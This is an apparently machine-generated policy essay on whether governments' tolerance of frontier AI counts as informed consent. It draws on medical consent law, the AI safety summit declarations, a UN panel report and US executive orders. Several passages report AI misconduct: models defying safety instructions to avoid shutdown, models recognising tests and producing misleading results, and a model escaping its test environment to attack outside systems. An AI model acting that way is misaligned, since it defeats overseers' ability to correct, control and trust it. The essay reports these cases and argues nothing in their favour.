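# Is government tolerance of frontier AI informed tolerance?

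## What would make a government's tolerance of a risk informed?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. A small number of companies, the developers, train these models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments let developers keep building this technology, even though senior people at several of these companies have said publicly that it carries a catastrophic risk, meaning possible harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control.

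Critics say that the companies are imposing this risk on people who never agreed to it. In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (September 2026), Émile P. Torres complains that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked the public whether it wanted their chatbots. Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* says that when company leaders name everyone's death as a possible outcome of their work, the sane response is to call 911 and report them.

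Governments have publicly acknowledged the danger of frontier AI since at least the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. Developers can therefore argue that if officials know the risk and still allow the work, nobody is acting behind society's back, because the bodies that decide such matters for society have considered this one. Whether that argument succeeds depends on how much officials know, whether permission given with that knowledge amounts to consent, and whether officials can consent for anyone but themselves.

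### Who has asked about permission

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, who worked on domestic policy in the Biden White House until June 2023, made the fullest early case that the public should decide whether to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their essay, *AGI and Democracy* (March 2024, though dated 2023 on the cover), uses AGI to mean a system that can perform any human cognitive function at least as well as the median human. They judged the models of the day to be far from that, a judgement that is now more dated than the rest of the essay. They objected that a few people at very few companies had chosen the goal, while public debate had dealt only with guardrails, meaning ways to make development safer, and not with whether to build AGI at all. They wanted a "democratic greenlight", an affirmative public decision to go ahead. They did not think the companies' own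 public consultations could supply one, because a company that invites input also controls what it may be about.

Near the end of their essay, Lazar and Pascal write that societies are already making this choice "passively, by default". They concede to the developers that letting the companies proceed is a choice, but deny that a choice made this way is good enough.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes the newsletter *Import AI*, has also asked, from inside the industry, how much permission AI developers need from society. His answers are in tension. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) said he had grown wary of proposals to require a licence to develop AI, because governments rarely hand back power, and whatever they receive today is the least they will have later. He still wanted them to monitor what AI systems can do. In October 2025, in *Import AI 431*, Clark (2025) said that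 the rest of the world "will surely want—and deserves—a vote over this", and that developers should tell far more people what worries them and then listen. But a vote means little unless somebody can enforce a "no", which is the power he had hesitated to create sixteen months earlier.

In a 2024 essay for Vox, the journalist Sigal Samuel examined the usual reasons for thinking that AI developers need no permission. One is that people consent to the technology by using it, and ChatGPT had 100 million active users within two months of its launch. Samuel answered that most users know little about the downsides, that many feel they would fall behind at work without the tools, and that someone who wants help with copy-editing has not agreed to the construction of a general machine intelligence. Another reason is that the public is too ignorant to direct inventors. Samuel accepted this for technical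 details but not for questions of direction, such as whether some kinds of AI should exist at all. (This argument also undermines the first, because people who understand too little to be asked their opinion also understand too little for their use of a chatbot to count as agreement.) Samuel answered the claim that nobody can stop a technology by citing human cloning and the moratorium on certain experiments that recombinant DNA researchers organised around the Asilomar conference of 1975.

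The complaint has since reached newspaper opinion pages. A columnist in South Africa's Daily Maverick asked when the rest of us consented to AI. Most of this writing is about the public's permission. The developers' reply relies instead on what officials have tolerated, and assessing it requires more precise terms than the debate has used so far.

### A town, a council and a chemical plant

Suppose a company runs a chemical plant at the edge of a town. The town council knows, as everyone does, that chemical plants can explode. The company keeps a log of the pressure in its reactor vessels, but the council has never seen it. The council could close the plant or ask the state legislature for the power to do so, but it has done neither.

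The councillors have heard that such plants explode, so their inaction is tolerance rather than plain ignorance. Tolerance here means not stopping an activity that one has, or could obtain, the power to stop. Philosophers usually use "toleration" more narrowly, to mean putting up with something one objects to because some further reason outweighs the objection. A council that is glad of the plant tolerates it only in the broad sense.

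Permission is a legal status. The plant has permission if the council has licensed it or if no rule forbids it to operate. The second kind can exist without anyone having thought about the plant, so permission alone is poor evidence of what the councillors thought.

Promotion goes further, because a council that gives the company a tax break and sends the mayor to cut the ribbon has taken a side. Something like this happened in the United States on 29 September 2026, when AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment to regulate themselves and President Trump added his own signature. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that the document leaves audits to the companies' own boards and assigns no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. In his reading, self-regulation thereby became state policy. Promotion also gives officials a reason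 not to look too closely, and the mayor may not want to read the log after cutting the ribbon, so promotion may be further from informed consent than it appears.

Consent differs in kind from all of these. It is an act by which a person or body with the authority to do so makes permissible what would otherwise wrong them. Without the patient's consent, a surgeon's incision would be an assault. Tolerance does not have this effect merely by lasting a long time. Under what lawyers call acquiescence, however, silence can count as acceptance if the silent party knew what was happening and others expected an objection.

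### What medicine requires of consent

Medical ethics has the most worked-out account of when consent is informed. The standard analysis has five elements:

- **Disclosure.** The doctor tells the patient the facts that matter, including the risks and the alternatives.
- **Understanding.** The patient grasps what the doctor has said.
- **Voluntariness.** Nobody coerces or manipulates the patient into the decision.
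- **Competence.** The patient is capable of making the decision, and the law recognises that capacity.
- **Authorisation.** The patient actually gives the go-ahead.

Doctors long decided for themselves how much to disclose, and told patients roughly what other doctors would have told them. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington instead measured disclosure by what a reasonable patient would want to know before deciding. Nearly half of the American states had adopted a version of that standard by 2016. Under the same standard, the town's chemical company could publish everything that such companies customarily publish and still disclose too little, if a reasonable councillor would have wanted the pressure log.

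Signing a consent form does not by itself make consent informed. Norma Jo Scott signed a routine one before a hysterectomy in Oklahoma. The operation left her with a fistula that leaked urine from her bladder, and she sued after needing three more operations. In her case, *Scott v. Bradford* (1979), the state's Supreme Court established that doctors must disclose material risks. It also required a patient who sues to show that she would have refused the treatment if she had known the risks. This second requirement is a problem for critics of AI policy, since some officials might allow frontier AI whatever the developers' files contained, for instance because they fear that a rival country will build it first. Disclosure to those officials would be incomplete, but the missing facts would not have changed their decision.

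In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguished two senses of informed consent. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a person who substantially understands the situation, and whom nobody else controls, intentionally gives another person the right to act. The second is effective consent, which satisfies the rules of an institution such as a hospital or court. A patient who signs a consent form without reading it has given effective consent but has not autonomously authorised the treatment. A mature fifteen-year-old who understands everything and agrees may have authorised it autonomously without giving effective consent. Faden and Beauchamp also insisted that authorising an act is more than going along with a proposal, because whoever authorises it takes on some of the responsibility for it.

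The distinction applies to governments better than one might expect. A ministry can receive a developer's safety document, file it and let a statutory deadline pass, completing every step the rules require without anyone there having understood the model. It would then have satisfied the rules in the same way Mrs Scott's form did. Other elements apply less well. Competence in a patient is mostly mental capacity, whereas in a public body it covers both technical skill and legal authority, and a body can easily have one without the other. Voluntariness is even harder to judge, since a town that depends on the plant's taxes is not quite free, though it is not under duress in any ordinary sense.

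Informed tolerance requires less than this. Whoever tolerates the activity need only know and understand the facts that matter to the choice. A council that had read every page of the log and still done nothing would show informed tolerance, but it would not yet have authorised anything.

### Generic and specific knowledge

The councillors know that plants like theirs can cause a catastrophe, but this knowledge is generic. They lack specific knowledge of their own plant. For an AI model, specific knowledge means knowing what that particular model can do, how likely it is to cause harm and how well its safeguards work. If the company has the log and the council does not, there is an information asymmetry that favours the company.

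Generic knowledge that plants can explode gives a council reason to ask about its own plant, and the council cannot later claim to be surprised that explosions happen. But this knowledge applies equally to the best-run plant in the country and to one that is a week from disaster, so the council cannot use it to tell which of the two it has.

Even the people who build AI models can have one of the two kinds of knowledge without the other. OpenAI was broadly right about the kinds of harm its language model GPT-2 might lead to, but wrong about their timing, scale and severity. In 2019 the company held back the full version of the model and published a list of feared misuses, including fake news, impersonation and automated spam. Clark, who worked there at the time, reported five years later that everything on the list had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out much later,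 and that the effects had so far been less significant than the company had expected. The list also missed what was probably the most disruptive use, the mass production of low-grade content for money.

The chemical plant analogy makes informed tolerance of frontier AI look easier than it is, for two reasons. First, chemical plants have exploded before, and an insurer can say roughly how often, so even a council that has never seen the pressure log can roughly estimate the danger. No frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind in question, so officials have no such record to use. Second, the pressure log exists, and the company could hand it over. With frontier AI, some of the facts that officials would most want, such as the probability that a given model will escape human control, may be facts that nobody has. Informed consent is still possible, because people can validly consent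 to experimental treatments whose risks are unknown when the doctor has told them what is unknown. An official can be well informed about a model in the same sense, but only if the developer shares its doubts along with its test results.

### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the developers' reply runs as follows.

1. Officials know that frontier AI carries a catastrophic risk.
2. Officials have, or could obtain, the power to stop developers from building it.
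3. Officials let developers continue.
4. When a competent authority knowingly permits a risk, its permission is consent or something close to it.
5. Officials can give that consent for the people who bear the risk.

If the premises are true, the people who bear the risk have consented, or nearly consented, through their officials. Premises 1 to 3 are about what governments know and do, and evidence can in principle settle them. Premises 4 and 5 are about what permission is worth and for whom.

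The argument is weakest in its use of the word "know". Public declarations establish premise 1 if it requires only generic knowledge. Premise 4 is plausible because we imagine an authority that has examined the particular thing it permits, as a licensing inspector does. If officials have only generic knowledge and premise 4 requires specific knowledge, both premises can be true, but they use "know" in different senses and the conclusion does not follow. A defender of the argument has to show either that officials have specific knowledge of the models or that generic knowledge is enough for consent.

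Evidence of what officials know therefore has to come from several sources. Declarations and statutes show that they are aware of the general danger. To judge their specific knowledge, one has to look at what governments can test, what developers must report to them, and what stays inside the companies. Officials may also have information without understanding it. Clark reported in *Import AI 377* that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt frontier development, believes strong laws will come only if policymakers "actually get it". The institute evidently thinks most of them do not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a 2026 essay that regulators often lack the information they would need to make complicated trade-offs, and his company published a proposed law on testing frontier models alongside it. A developer has its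 own reasons for preferring one testing law to another, but it is odd for a developer to say this if it also hopes to rely on regulators' informed permission.

The evidence on whether governments have the power to stop frontier AI development consists of existing law, the laws that legislatures could pass, and precedent. Lazar and Pascal, like Samuel, cite human cloning, which suggests that societies can decline a technology. Clark told BBC Newsnight that the AI industry has a gas pedal but no brake pedal, which is evidence that governments lack this power now but leaves open whether they could obtain it. His GPT-2 retrospective gives a more serious reason for doubt. By his estimate, training a model of that class cost at most about $100,000 in 2019 and at most $500 by 2024, and he concluded that nobody can control a technology whose price falls so fast. This is strong evidence that governments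 can't keep an old capability out of people's hands for good, but much weaker evidence that they can't stop frontier development, because the newest models are always expensive to train and few companies can afford to do it. A harder limit is that each government can stop only the developers within its reach.

The easiest premise to establish is that officials let developers continue, and the only real doubt is about what they are letting continue. In a 2026 interview, the journalist Derek Thompson asked Clark why private firms should be allowed to build AI for profit if it is as dangerous as Anthropic's comparisons imply, given that American law does not let them build nuclear weapons. Clark answered that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once, and that society has to work out how to govern such factories. He may well be right, but his answer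 complicates the appeal to permission, because a council that approved a car factory has not approved bombs made on the same line.

Premise 4 is that knowingly permitting a risk is as good as consenting to it. Whether that is true depends partly on the tests that courts and philosophers apply to silence, and partly on how regulators have treated other dangers they knew about and allowed. Faden and Beauchamp's account counts against the premise, because they require an intentional act of authorising, and merely not prohibiting something is hardly such an act.

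The last premise concerns people who have no part in the decision. A 2023 trade article, TDWI's *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose buyer signs consent forms, while the pedestrian it hits has signed nothing. Officials differ from the buyer because, in democracies, voters choose them to make decisions on other people's behalf, including decisions about danger. The council may therefore be able to accept the plant's risk for the town. It is much less clear that it can do so for the village downwind, across the county line, whose residents can't vote in the council's elections. With AI, most of the world is in the village's position. Görgen, writing from Brazil, describes the governments of the Global South as watching from the sidelines while Washington and the companies settle the terms.

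## What have governments acknowledged about catastrophic AI risk, and do they still hold to it?

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The summit's declaration is the main evidence for the first premise of the developers' argument, that officials know the risk. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union supported the declaration, including the United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading models.

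### The Bletchley Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) contains the sentence that people usually cite, which begins, "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The countries traced this harm to the most significant capabilities of frontier models. People might deliberately misuse those capabilities, or there might be "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system does something its makers did not want and they cannot easily correct it. The countries were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

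In the declaration, the governments gave no probability or date and named no model. They attributed the danger partly to capabilities that "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". So they knew about the risk in general terms and admitted that they lacked specific knowledge of it.

That admission helps the developers' case a little, since people can knowingly accept an unknown risk, but the countries did not say that they accepted this one. They called a better understanding of it "especially urgent" and set themselves an agenda of identifying risks, building shared scientific evidence, and developing safety tests and expertise inside government. Signing a statement that a risk is poorly understood and urgently needs study does not amount to consenting to it.

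A developer could reply that the delegates knew of an alternative and did not choose it. In March 2023 an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had asked companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. At Bletchley the countries instead praised AI's "enormous global opportunities" and recommended "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation. This is good evidence that they deliberately tolerated frontier development, but weaker evidence that they had weighed the risk. The UK government (2023) announced the agreement on the first of the summit's two days, so the wording was settled before most of the talks.

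The declaration is also awkward for developers because of how it assigns responsibility. The countries gave every actor a role in safety but put "a particularly strong responsibility" on those who build unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems. Faden and Beauchamp insisted that anyone who authorises an act shares responsibility for it, but the governments at Bletchley mostly assigned it to the companies.

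The document is not binding. No parliament had to ratify it, and a country that ignores it faces no penalty. The countries "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", and on transparency they only encourage developers to share their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. The British government classifies the text as a policy paper. New Zealand joined in October 2024, bringing the number of countries to 29.

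### The summits after Bletchley

At the next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, a smaller group of governments issued a leaders' declaration welcoming the growing agreement that AI systems need safeguards (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a more informative document, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Its list of countries omits Brazil, China and Ireland, which had supported Bletchley, and adds Mexico and New Zealand. China's absence was a choice, since its representatives attended the ministerial meetings, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

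The ministers described the danger more concretely than their colleagues had at Bletchley. The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that they spoke of "severe risks", such as a model that helps non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or one that can "evade human oversight". They also agreed to work out the thresholds at which a model's abilities would make its risk severe. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, officials promised proposals over the coming months.

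The governments never agreed on thresholds, and the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, ended without any. Agreed thresholds would have mattered a good deal to the developers' argument. A government that says which risks are too great implies which ones it will accept, and it has to know something about particular models to tell which side of the threshold they fall on.

The Paris statement was about inclusive and sustainable AI and contains nothing on catastrophe or loss of control. About sixty countries signed it, including China. The United States and Britain did not, for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, complained in his speech there of too much worry about safety, whereas the British government said the text did too little on national security and global governance. Whether a country signed is therefore a poor measure of its concern about risk. At the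 fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, nearly ninety countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration on spreading AI's benefits. The United States, Britain and China all endorsed it, but it does not mention catastrophe either.

These two texts do not show that governments have retracted their earlier acknowledgements, because each host chose its own theme and a government can believe in a danger without mentioning it in every communiqué. Still, the broadest agreements omit the danger, and the governments that wanted thresholds in Seoul did not insist on them afterwards.

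### Expert reports, a European law and a Chinese framework

The Bletchley summit also led governments to commission a regular scientific review, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, according to the page for the interim version's summary, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out in February 2026. Both editions treated loss of control as a serious topic, but the experts disagreed about how likely it was. Some thought it implausible, some likely, and others fairly unlikely but bad enough to need attention. Governments nominated many of the advisers, but the findings are the experts' own. A minister who received the report knew that specialists took the danger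 seriously and disagreed about how great it was.

The European Union wrote a version of the concern into law. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers to assess and reduce the "systemic risk" of the most capable general-purpose models, meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This is broader than catastrophic risk, since a model that spread discrimination across a continent could qualify. But the Act's preamble repeats the Bletchley phrase about unintended issues of control and adds that models might copy themselves. In the code of practice that accompanies the Act, published in July 2025, loss of control is one of four risks that participating developers must always examine. The other three are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers that decline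 to sign the code must still comply with the Act.

China's fullest official statement on catastrophic AI risk is the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee issued in September 2024. Its list of risks includes future systems that acquire resources on their own, replicate themselves and try to take control from humans. The second version, issued a year later, made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. The framework is guidance, not law, but it describes the danger more bluntly than anything China signed abroad.

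### The UN panel and "We can no longer say we did not know"

In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a panel of forty scientists and other experts to assess AI for every member state. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026 in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026).

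The panel described AI's benefits at length, from earlier detection of breast cancer to faster drug design. On the risks, it warned that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and the methods for managing them "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It was most specific about AI agents, which plan and act towards goals with little supervision. It found that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking", and that the risk of losing control of an agent grows significantly as people give it more freedom to act.

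The panel had experiments to cite, which the delegates at Bletchley mostly did not. In laboratory tests, models had violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models were also getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. The panel added that developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and that some forecasters expect this to speed up progress further and make control harder. In a statement released by the United Nations (2026), Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow.

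Panel members also described how little governments can check. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Some companies hold back models they judge too risky, but they set those limits themselves and nobody outside verifies them. Independent bodies do this work in medicines and aviation, but the panel concluded that assurance of safety for frontier AI "largely depends on developer goodwill". It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

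In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that the panel's assessment was going to every government that morning and added, "We can no longer say we did not know." After it was delivered on 1 July 2026, no member state could plausibly claim that nobody had warned it, but delivery does not show that anyone in a ministry read the assessment.

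The panel's assessment gave governments notice of its findings, but receiving it did not mean they agreed. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and they stated that their conclusions do not represent the United Nations or any government. The Bletchley Declaration, by contrast, was an acknowledgement, because governments put their own names to it.

The notice goes further than Guterres's remark in one respect. Since July 2026, every government has had it in writing that developers know things about their models that officials do not. A government that carries on as before can no longer say it thought the companies' disclosures were complete. A developer might call continuing an informed decision to proceed without full information. It might equally be neglect, and the record of who received what does not show which.

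The table lists the main documents. Its last column is the most useful for judging how far governments have recognised the most serious form of the risk.

| Date | Document | Who stands behind it | What it acknowledges | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Yes, as "issues of control" |
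| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU; not China | "Severe risks", including chemical and biological weapons | Yes, as evading human oversight |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act (in force) | EU, as binding law | "Systemic risk" from the most capable models | Yes, in the preamble and the 2025 code of practice |
| September 2024, revised 2025 | China's AI Safety Governance Framework | A national standards committee | A range of risks, some of them extreme | Yes |
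| January 2025 and February 2026 | International AI Safety Reports | Independent experts, many nominated by governments | Several severe risks, with disagreement on likelihood | Yes |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | About 60 countries; not the US or UK | The need for safe and trustworthy AI | No |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | The need for secure and trustworthy AI | No |
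| July 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Possible "catastrophic outcomes" | Yes |

### What leaders said in September 2026

World leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly in late September 2026, two months after news that an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The panel had just published a brief on the incident. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes how Guterres opened the debate on 22 September by calling for more oversight and for "responsible pacing" of AI.

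President Trump spoke less than an hour later and said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology, which he proposed renaming "super intelligence". He argued that the people who now warn that AI will kill everyone are the same people who once said global warming would kill everyone within twelve years. But as Borenstein pointed out, the 2018 UN climate report that Trump had in mind gave twelve years as the time until warming passed an agreed limit, and did not predict that everybody would die. Even if it had, a failed climate forecast would be poor evidence about AI, and many of the people issuing the AI warnings run AI companies.

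Other leaders took the danger more seriously, though few said much about catastrophe. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, called for strong controls and said he preferred cooperation to competing or slowing down. Emmanuel Macron of France spoke about protecting children. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told business leaders that he wanted a single set of global principles and standards, and that AI would be the main focus of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. The computer scientist Henry Hoffmann complained to Borenstein that Guterres had turned the issue into a science-fiction film and Trump into a non-issue, when the useful argument was about which mechanisms would keep powerful systems under control.

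The Security Council discussed the subject the next day. At its open debate on AI a year earlier, speakers had warned that misuse of the technology, especially by armed forces, could threaten humanity's existence, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*. This time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI could be a "risk to humanity as a whole" if the world managed it poorly. He asked governments to agree that AI must not help anyone build biological weapons, to find ways to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing.

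Altman also told the council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that democratic processes and accountable governments must shape them, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Bengio, who addressed the same meeting, called the dangers "real and imminent". According to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026), he pointed out that the companies themselves admit catastrophic risks, and he asked for a licensing system for frontier AI.

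These speeches fit poorly with the claim that society has already given its permission through its officials. A company head who asks governments to start making the important decisions presumably does not think they have made them. The request does not prove good faith, because companies can call for rules in general while resisting each particular one, and common standards can suit large firms that already meet them. But the session is strong evidence of what officials heard. The leaders of two frontier developers described the risk in person to the fifteen members of the UN Security Council, in terms that were clearly more than a routine disclaimer.

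The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, gave the plainest acknowledgement of the week. He said the company leaders were telling governments that "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster", and added that "we cannot ignore them because they are right". France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said the world must now regulate AI as it had the atom. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, talked mainly about other subjects, defending each country's right to choose its own AI technology, promoting open-source models, and warning against unnamed powers that seek "digital hegemony".

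Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered for the United States. He said that worries about controlling AI are "not a reason to pause its further development" or to build new global institutions around it. Trump had said that the people warning of catastrophe were wrong. Kratsios's position leads to the same policy, but someone could hold it and still think the worries have some basis. His statement is the closest thing in the public record to an American official considering the risk and choosing to go on.

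### What Trump appears to believe

The president's other remarks are less consistent than the General Assembly speech. In late July, after the OpenAI incident, he told the Daily Signal that "we're looking at controls" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals if He’s Looking at AI Controls*). He described the technology as "freewheeling a little bit", but he did not want restrictions that would let China overtake the United States. He also said that China has virtually no controls, though it has required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023. By mid-September he was pushing back against industry figures who wanted more oversight, according to Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation* (2026). A report the same day was headlined *Trump Condemns Warnings From AI Experts As A ‘Sick Conspiracy’* (Hill, 2026).

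Even in his UN speech of 22 September, Trump said that AI is "actually amazing, but we have to be careful" (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). He went further in October. While explaining again why he disliked the word "artificial", he said that the technology can sometimes become "too super" and that people need to watch for this. The quotation comes from the Russian state broadcaster RT (*Трамп призвал не допустить, чтобы ИИ стал «слишком супер»*, 2026) and is translated back into English from Russian, so the exact wording may not be reliable.

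His remarks suggest that he thinks AI needs some watching, regards talk of human extinction as a hoax, and cares most about beating China. He has been most consistent on the last point, which he gave as his reason both in July, when he was considering controls, and in September, when he was mocking them. Since he believes that whoever masters the technology first wins, better information about a model's dangers might not change his policy. *Scott v. Bradford* raised the same difficulty for the critics.

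### Does an acknowledgement outlast the government that made it?

Joe Biden's administration joined the Bletchley Declaration for the United States, and Trump's inherited it. Britain has also changed government, from Conservative to Labour. Its government website now labels the Seoul press release as the work of "the 2022 to 2024 Sunak Conservative government", but that is a routine archive notice. New Zealand joined the declaration some months after Labour took office in Britain. Labour ministers have gone further than the Conservatives did, and no Conservative minister at Bletchley said anything as strong as Miliband did in New York. Because the Labour government has made its own acknowledgement, Britain's position doesn't depend on whether the earlier one still counts.

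In the American case, the change of president raises the question of whether the acknowledgement still holds. Under international law, obligations belong to the state rather than to the government of the day, which is why a new president inherits his predecessor's treaties. William Howard Taft, then Chief Justice of the United States, applied this rule to Costa Rica in the Tinoco arbitration of 1923. A public statement can also bind a state if its leaders meant it to. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held France to its leaders' announcements that it would stop testing weapons in the atmosphere, because they had meant to commit the country. The Bletchley text shows no such intention, so Trump inherits very little obligation from it.

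A new government inherits only some of what the previous one knew. The files remain, many civil servants stay on, and new officials can look up what their predecessors were told and what they agreed to. The United States therefore cannot claim that it never heard of catastrophic AI risk. The acknowledgement of 2023 still shows that the American state had warning, and the UN panel's report has since renewed that warning.

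The developers' first premise requires a government to believe in the danger, and a new government does not inherit the beliefs of the last one. Nobody can know something he thinks is false. A president who regards the danger as a hoax knows only that scientists assert it. Suppose the old town council had recorded in its minutes that the chemical plant might explode, and voters then replaced it with councillors who think stories of exploding plants are a conspiracy. The minutes would still be on file, but if the new council let the plant run, it would not be accepting the risk of an explosion, because it would believe the plant was safe.

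Developers can fairly reply that a president who hears the warnings and discounts them is like a patient who decides that a doctor's warning is exaggerated and signs the form anyway. Doctors often meet such patients. The doctor has done what the law requires, and the consent is normally valid. In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, the president's consent would be effective, but it would be much harder to call it autonomous authorisation, because a president who discounts the warnings may not understand what he is agreeing to.

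The comparison with the doctor also raises a problem specific to the developers. Altman and Amodei have told the Security Council that the risk is real. If they also rely on Trump's permission, they are relying on someone who gave it partly because he thinks they are wrong. Suppose a surgeon expects serious complications, and the patient agrees to the operation only because he takes the surgeon's warning for a scare story. The surgeon would have a signed form, but could hardly say that the patient had accepted the danger the surgeon expected.

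Kratsios's position would help the developers more, since it does not depend on disbelief in the risk. Because the president and his science adviser give different reasons for the same policy, it is unclear whose state of mind counts as the government's. Kratsios spoke three years after Bletchley but just as generally, about AI development as a whole rather than what any particular model could do.

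## What can governments see of frontier models?

By the time Kratsios spoke in New York, a testing centre in his own government had spent nearly two years examining individual models. Officials learn about such models in a few ways: some governments order developers to report to them, some test models that developers submit voluntarily, and the European Union, China and three American states have disclosure laws.

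A channel supports the developers' argument if it gives officials specific knowledge of a model, and supports it better if it also covers internal deployment (a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release). A model can do damage without ever going on sale, as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed.

### The reporting duty of 2023

Two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the closest the United States has come to a general duty to tell the government about frontier models. It required companies to report to the Department of Commerce if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. No known model had used that much computing yet, so the requirement was meant for the next generation of models.

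Companies had to report what they were training and how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also had to report how the model had done in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model cause harm. The dangers listed in the order included weapons, hacking and models that evade human control by deception. According to Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to require these reports. That Korean War statute lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. A company that wilfully refuses commits a crime, though the maximum fine is $10,000.

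The duty began with training, so it applied even to models that a company never released. Officials would have seen the developer's account of its own tests, not the model itself, but that account is still specific knowledge. Commerce began asking for reports in early 2024. That September it proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it never finished the rule. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, as he told Congress in *House Document 119-28* (White House, 2025). Any reports Commerce had received by then describe models that are now several generations old.

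### Executive Order 14409

For the next sixteen months there was no general federal rule on the subject. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals at length with the defence of government computers and sets out a procedure for frontier models in section 3.

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests, for "advanced cyber capabilities". They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model.
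2. A developer may ask the government whether a model that it is still developing passes the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model passes, the developer may give agencies access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

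The word "may" makes steps 2 and 3 optional. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered a single week would still comply with the order. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which can be well before the public does.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for that language. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, secured the voluntary design and the 30-day window, while others wanted to make the testing mandatory. But the clause limits only section 3. Officials keep whatever powers they have under other laws, and they used some of those powers ten days later.

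A developer can decline to take part without breaking any rule. The NSA must maintain its benchmark whether or not a given company cooperates, so Breaking Defense (2026) argues that nobody can opt out of the agency's side of the scheme, which is true on paper. But the agency can run the benchmark only on models it can access, and before release it normally needs the developer's help to get access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the scheme could also miss a dangerous model if officials drew the criteria too narrowly or if 30 days is too short to find the problem.

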